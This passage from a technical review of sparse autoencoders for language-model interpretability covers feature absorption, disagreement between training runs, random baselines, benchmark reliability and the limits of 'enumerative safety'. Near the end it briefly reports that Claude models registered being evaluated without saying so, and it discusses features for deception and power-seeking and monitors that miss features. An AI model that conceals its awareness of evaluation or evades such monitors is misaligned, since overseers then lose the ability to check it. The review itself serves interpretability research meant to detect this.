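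Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lowest curve. These results undermine that method, because below the true L0, the true dictionary would have higher reconstruction error than a dictionary of mixtures.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose judging L0 indirectly, by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms that mix true features share components, so they resemble one another more than the true atoms do. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, it was lowest where SAEs did best on probing tasks, at a higher L0 than most published SAEs use. But the toy features were perpendicular, which gives the true dictionary the lowest possible average. If a language model stores related features in similar directions, the lowest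 average may not occur at the right L0.

When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on equally common features, the features were independent, and the SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0. Absorption, hedging and a wrong L0 therefore do not explain the SAEs' failures in that test.

### Agreement between runs

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can at least test whether two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of such pairs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its atom both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

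Only 42% of latents were shared for TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. These matches are not due to chance, since the best of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.16.

One harmless explanation for the differences between runs is that the model has far more features than the SAE has latents, and each run learns a different selection. Results from nine runs are evidence against the simplest version of this, in which every feature is equally likely to turn up in a run. In that case, a latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from each other run, and only about 1% of latents would be absent from all eight others. The actual figure was about 35%. Either some features are much harder to find than others, or many of the latents found in only one run are not features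 of the model.

There is some evidence for both. Latents that appeared in every run were mostly the more frequently active ones, which suggests that rare features are harder to find. Latents that appeared in only one run had lower interpretability scores on average, although many had clear descriptions.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss and its many local minima. That would be a failure of optimisation, which one might expect because learning the best dictionary is NP-hard, but the experiment does not show that these instances are hard for every algorithm. Agreement improved with longer training, which suggests that some runs were still moving towards a common solution. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, so it depends on the objective. Absorption is probably not the main cause, since it usually becomes less common when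 more latents are active, but agreement fell.

A later study supports a different cause. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents are individually weak but lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. The data may not determine a single set of atoms within such a subspace, so each run can end with a different set.

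### SAEs of different sizes

If latents were the model's basic units, a larger SAE should keep the latents of a smaller one, with the same meanings, and add new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Shi and colleagues describe two of their experiments.

In the first, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction, and adding all of them reduced the squared error by about 10%. The smaller SAE had therefore missed information that the larger one captured, which is unsurprising given its limited number of latents.

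The second experiment trained another SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2 to test whether that SAE's latents can be broken down further. The meta-SAE's 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance of the atoms, using about four latents per atom. Random directions would explain well under a tenth, so the atoms clearly share components. In one example, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

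A sparsity objective should produce this result, because one latent for Einstein incurs a smaller penalty than three latents for the separate properties, just as one merged atom incurs a smaller penalty than two for "short". The result therefore suggests that the objective causes the merging. But the meta-SAE analyses only the directions of the atoms, so it does not show that GPT-2 itself uses "German" and "physicist" as separate features when it processes the name.

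The same team also compared two smaller SAEs, with 3,072 latents each, that differed only in their starting weights. They found that 94% of the atoms in one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some atom in the other. This criterion is looser than that of Paulo and Belrose, but they too found that smaller SAEs agree more. Hedging should also be worst in smaller SAEs, so a high score can mean that both SAEs learned the same mixtures.

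Song and colleagues (2025) propose making consistency between runs a standard for SAE research. Runs can agree without having found the true features, but if they disagree, at least one has not found the full set.

### Whether more data help

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, keeping the other settings fixed. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed almost as well as the reference, and probing accuracy was broadly similar across all four token budgets. Interpretability scores sometimes fell as the data increased.

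The atoms themselves needed much more data. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Too little data is therefore one reason for disagreement, and reconstruction error does not reveal it. However, 100% may not be the right benchmark for the 29%, because the reference is only one SAE and two SAEs with the full budget might not agree completely either.

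Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data should make SAEs converge on the same atoms. Suppose one SAE trains on all the data and another on a random fixed fraction of them. As the data grow, their atoms become the same up to order if three main conditions hold:

- Both training losses approach the same expected loss.
- Training gets close to the minimum of its loss.
- All minima of the expected loss have the same atoms, up to order.

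More data helps only with the first condition. It does not help a run escape a local minimum or choose between equally good dictionaries. Even if all three conditions hold, the dictionary that the runs agree on is the one that minimizes the loss, which may be the absorbed dictionary when features are hierarchical.

### Random baselines

Researchers usually judge SAEs on language models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores with SAEs that could learn only part of what an ordinary SAE learns:

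- A *frozen decoder* keeps its atoms at random directions while the encoder trains.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps its rows random while the thresholds and the decoder train.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each atom move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

In the main comparison, the best baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a single attribute, such as a city's country.

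No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

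Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But in the probing test, where chance is 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves nearly nine tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

The frozen-decoder SAE can score well on probing because probing uses only the latents' outputs, which come from the encoder, and its encoder is trained normally. Its random atoms also follow the overall covariance of the activations, so they carry some information about the data. With 73,728 latents, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any common concept. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the atoms match the true features.

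The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker control than the word "frozen" implies. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random atom has practically no chance of having a given true feature within its permitted range. But an atom at the edge of that range has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, which leaves room for a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. It could therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, whereas the best of the 73,728 random atoms would reach only about 0.1. This baseline is closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random one. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still permits a perpendicular component of 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

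In the two other settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs and baselines both had editing scores close to 0.5, so the scores could not distinguish them. A different causal test, by Makelov and colleagues, did distinguish them. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE with a frozen random decoder was markedly worse than a trained one at controlling how GPT-2 identifies the person a sentence refers to.

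The baselines show that several popular scores would be almost as good if the atoms were wrong. They do not show that the trained dictionaries are wrong, so they do not support any of the four causes of failure. For the same reason, the similar scores of frozen and trained TopK SAEs do not establish Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of the synthetic data.

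The interpretability scores in this comparison are averages over 200 random latents per SAE, and a sample of 200 out of 73,728 will usually include none of the ten most frequently active latents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents that contribute most to the codes are less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates of one another. The ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

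### How reliable the benchmarks are

Even a suitable test is of little use if its score changes between evaluations of the same SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs. Chanin first evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

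The threshold for probing with one latent was 0.035. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by only 0.03, so a single evaluation of each could not have established which was better. The threshold for interpretability was 0.016, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. These thresholds come from a different SAE, so they are only a guide. A version of the probing test that used 113 datasets instead of five had a threshold of 0.004 and was the most reliable test overall.

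Two tests had a more basic fault. Both switch off latents associated with one concept and measure the effect on classifiers for that concept and for others. With 500 latents switched off, scores fell as the SAEs trained, so both tests would rank an early checkpoint above the finished SAE.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, three times each. Researchers typically compare variations this small when they propose a new design. Only seven of 34 measures separated the four variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, including the standard probing test with one latent, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs.

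According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the audit on *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs whose average match with the true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 all had accuracy above 0.99 on the standard probing test. The test therefore did not separate fairly good dictionaries from poor ones. The audit also included an ideal SAE with the true atoms and exact codes, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on one of the two tests that switch off latents.

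## What this means for listing every feature of a model

A dictionary with wrong or missing atoms can still help a researcher notice something unexpected in a model, but *enumerative safety* needs a far more accurate and complete one. Enumerative safety is the hope of checking a model by listing all its features and confirming that none of them drives dangerous behaviour. Elhage and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and their co-author Chris Olah returned to it in his 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*. They wanted to be justifiably confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone thinks of testing, while a complete list of features would support a claim about everything the model computes with, including problems nobody had anticipated.

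Elhage and colleagues expected such a list to include some unsavoury features, since a model has to represent deception to follow a crime novel. They had in mind subtler claims than the absence of these features, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain *circuits*, the chains of connected features that carry out a task. Checking such a claim requires knowing how the features connect as well as what they are.

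Superposition is the main obstacle to listing every feature. Without it, a researcher could find one feature direction, remove it from the activations and search what remains for the next one. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, removing 4,096 independent directions leaves nothing to search, even though more than 995,000 features are still unlisted.

### What the list would need

The list has to be complete, because a single missing feature could be the dangerous one. The missing features would tend to be the rare ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. A feature active on one token in ten billion has a 45% chance of never occurring in that many activations, and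 training cannot create an atom for a feature that never occurs. A harmful feature might well be this rare if it is active only in unusual situations.

The codes also have to be right on unusual inputs, but SAE encoders did badly on synthetic data when familiar features appeared in new combinations. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Bal (2026) in which some latents stayed inactive whenever a true feature was present, even though their atoms matched it. A monitor that relied on such a latent would miss a listed feature every time it appeared.

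Researchers would also need evidence that no feature is missing, and a low reconstruction error does not provide it. Suppose a feature is active on one activation in a million and accounts for 1% of the squared length of those activations. Leaving it out adds about one part in 100 million to the unexplained share of the total squared length, and that share is often above 10% for an SAE on a language model. Even an error of zero would not show that every feature had been found, because a dictionary that merges "dog" with "animal" can reconstruct every activation perfectly.

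All this assumes that a model consists of features that one could list. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who also tested inference-time optimisation, argues that weaker versions of this assumption are probably true and the strong versions probably false. If they are false, Smith doubts that checking every feature is a good strategy. Days of the week are a possible counterexample. Shi and colleagues report that several language models represent them around a circle. In two of these models, replacing only the part of the activation in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation. An SAE might cover the circle with several atoms, each for one stretch of it, and none of those entries would describe the circle. (A set of correlated one-dimensional features can also produce such a circle, so the example does not decide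 the question.)

### Why the features in use might be easy to read

The hardness results would matter much less if a network could use only features that are easy to read. To influence the output, a feature must change what some later layer does. Each layer consists of a few matrix products and simple non-linear functions, so it can read only what it can extract from the activation with little computation. This is the reasoning behind Bricken and colleagues' worry about methods that are "too strong", such as exact compressed sensing, which "the neural network certainly isn't doing".

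On this view, a one-pass encoder is a safeguard, because a more powerful encoder could compute things that the network never computes. For example, the activations for a transcript of a chess game may contain enough information to work out who is winning. A deep encoder could learn to work this out and produce a clean "White is winning" latent, even if the network only tracks the moves. The list of the network's features would then include something that only the encoder computes. An encoder with one matrix and one threshold is much less capable of such extra computation.

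Matching pursuit SAEs track features poorly on *SynthSAEBench*, which fits this view, but nobody knows whether a language model's features stand out from the interference as clearly as the benchmark's do.

The argument also suggests that the list of features might be shorter than feared. A layer can store an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, but a feature that no later layer can read has no effect. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that, for certain families of true-or-false tasks with sparse inputs, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task in a family than a layer needs to store the tasks' outputs. A network can therefore compute fewer features than it can store.

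Even if every feature in use can be detected with little computation, SAE training may not find that computation. In absorption, for example, a linear probe easily detects "starts with S" even where the SAE's latent for it does not activate.

### Decoding over several layers

A network can also take more than one step to read a feature. A one-pass encoder could not decode the three atoms in a plane, but a small hidden layer was enough to do so, and a language model has dozens of layers in which it could do something similar. Restricting the encoder to one pass may therefore exclude features that the model uses.

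A defender of simple encoders can answer that once the later layers have separated the features, an SAE on one of those layers can find them. This works if each feature is separated from the others at some layer, but the researcher then needs a dictionary for every layer and has to trace how the dictionaries relate.

A feature might never appear on its own in a network, because the network can compute with mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with 100 inputs and 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each input. The straightforward method uses two neurons per input, one for $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ and one for $\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can handle 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, they shared neurons, and the network handled more than 40 of them.

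Roughly speaking, in one of the arrangements they found, a neuron computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2)$ and passes its value to output 1 with weight ½ and to output 2 with weight 2.

- If only input 2 is active, with $x_2 = -1$, the neuron's value is ½. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives a small error of ¼.
- If only input 1 is active, with $x_1 = 1$, the neuron's value is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives 4 when it should receive nothing. A second neuron detects this case and pushes output 2 below zero, and the final ReLU removes the negative value.

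The first neuron carries a mixture, and the network corrects the worst of the interference afterwards. Errors remain, mostly when both inputs are active, which is rare because the inputs are sparse. The toy network separates the results at its output because it was trained to. A language model isn't trained to separate them between layers, so it could pass mixtures from one layer to the next and clean them up only as much as its predictions require. Whether real models do this on a large scale is unknown. If they do, a list of separate features would describe an idealised computation and leave out the errors, which also affect what the model does.

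### Reading a feature and finding it

Even if the network reads each of its features with one matrix product, a researcher who has only the activations still has to find the right matrix. The network doesn't need this search, because training adjusts the weights that write a feature together with the weights that read it. In the NP-hardness proof for dictionaries of two atoms, the hardness likewise comes only from finding the atoms, since computing the sparse codes is easy once the atoms are known.

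Neither the worst-case proofs nor the observation that networks do not solve NP-hard problems shows whether dictionary learning is easy or hard for language models.

But a researcher studying an open model has its weights as well as its activations. Each neuron in the MLP layers (the layers that apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately) has a row of weights that specifies the direction in the layer's input that the neuron responds to. These rows may already be the right dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and uses the neurons directly to trace circuits.

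In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further. Cammarata helped find the early examples of superposition in image models and now argues that researchers misread them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's response) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

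If this is right, the units are known in advance and there is no dictionary to learn, so neither of the NP-hard problems arises. Enumerative safety would still be some way off. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2–4% of them is 40,000 to 80,000. Cammarata also says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations, where more meanings appear. A description of a neuron is also based on the texts on which someone observed it. Responding to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field set out to explain, and even anticipate, harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A standard collection of texts is least likely to contain those situations.

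### What SAEs leave unexplained

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct might be noise, or it might contain features missing from the dictionary. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in this error, using 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Their results show that the errors are systematic. A linear map from the original activation to the error vector explained 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A similar prediction explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

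They call the predictable part *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers they examined, wider SAEs had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a fixed L0. They suspect that nonlinear error does not consist of features that a larger dictionary would capture. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Restoring either part improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

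Error classed as "nonlinear" can still come from ordinary missing features, because these can also be hard to predict linearly. Suppose that missing features account for a share $a$ of the activations' variance, that all features occur independently, and that both the missing and the learned directions spread evenly over the space. The best linear prediction of the error is then $a$ times the activation, and it explains only a share $a$ of the error. The remainder, $a(1-a)$ of the total variance, would count as nonlinear. This is 0.19 when $a = 0.25$, and a wider SAE that reduced $a$ to 0.15 would lower it to 0.13. Engels and colleagues saw no such fall in the middle layers, so missing features of this simple kind do not explain their result.

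Too low a limit on the number of active features (L0) might explain the nonlinear error. At an L0 of 60, an SAE has to drop every feature ranked 61st or lower on each activation, and which features it drops depends nonlinearly on the activation. Widening the dictionary does not relax this limit. The nonlinear error did fall when L0 was higher, which fits the earlier evidence that many SAEs use too low an L0.

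The encoder seems to be a minor cause of the reconstruction error. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit at the same L0, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. So for these SAEs, a better greedy solver with the same atoms and the same budget would leave most of the error.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. The specialised SAEs had a smaller reconstruction error on clinical text, and that error had less linear structure, which suggests that too few of the general SAEs' atoms represented clinical features. A set of specialised dictionaries might therefore come closer to a complete list of features, but only for the subjects chosen for training.

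The largest dictionaries are also far from complete. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Shi and colleagues, Templeton's team found latents for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, and changing selected latents altered the model's output in the expected way. Even so, the team expected to have found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has. They also examined groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. According to Engels and colleagues' summary of that work, an SAE is more likely to have learned a concept that occurs often, so the gaps are largest among rare features.

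The unexplained part also limits claims about circuits. To make a circuit of latents reproduce a model's behaviour, researchers add *error nodes*, which carry whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the main stream of activations between layers, the model's performance collapsed. A claim that no deception feature takes part in a circuit doesn't cover the computation that passes through its error nodes.

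The loss can look small or large depending on the scale used to measure it. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model typically reduced its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq extrapolated this from curves relating loss to training compute. In replies, Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed and called the usual "loss recovered" figures misleadingly large. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the claim seemed true but that converting to compute was difficult, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

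### How laboratories have judged SAEs

When Anthropic announced the work by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, it described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". Expectations have since become more modest, partly because of tests on practical tasks. According to Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that five supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, were better than SAE latents at detecting 500 named concepts in two Gemma models. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple probes also did better on average, even with scarce data or wrong labels, which might have favoured SAEs.

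These tests all start from a concept that someone has already named. An SAE can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, and Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons do not measure this benefit. Enumerative safety depends on this ability, so the negative results do not directly refute the idea. They do show that an SAE is usually the wrong tool for monitoring a danger that researchers can already describe.

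Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had also published negative results on such tasks, announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the next day, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being evaluated.

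Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that its priorities have shifted substantially towards safety work intended to have an effect within about 18 months. The reasons include recent incidents that need investigation and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons concern urgency and leave open whether a full decomposition is possible, but two of the laboratories best placed to attempt one now give it less priority.

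Work on SAEs has continued despite both laboratories' shifts. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them "a valuable tool", in a report on a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lists SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, including a set from Alibaba. Goodfire, by contrast, withdrew its SAE demonstration and programming interface in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which gives no reason. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on neurons at Goodfire during talks about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

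Anthropic has also built a tool that does not use a simple encoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which uses two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

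This encoder is as powerful as the model itself, so the old worry about methods that are "too strong" fully applies. The describing model's explanation of an activation could include inferences that the original model never computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Their tool explains one activation at a time, in free text, and produces no dictionary, so it can help investigate a suspicious answer but cannot list what else the model can represent.
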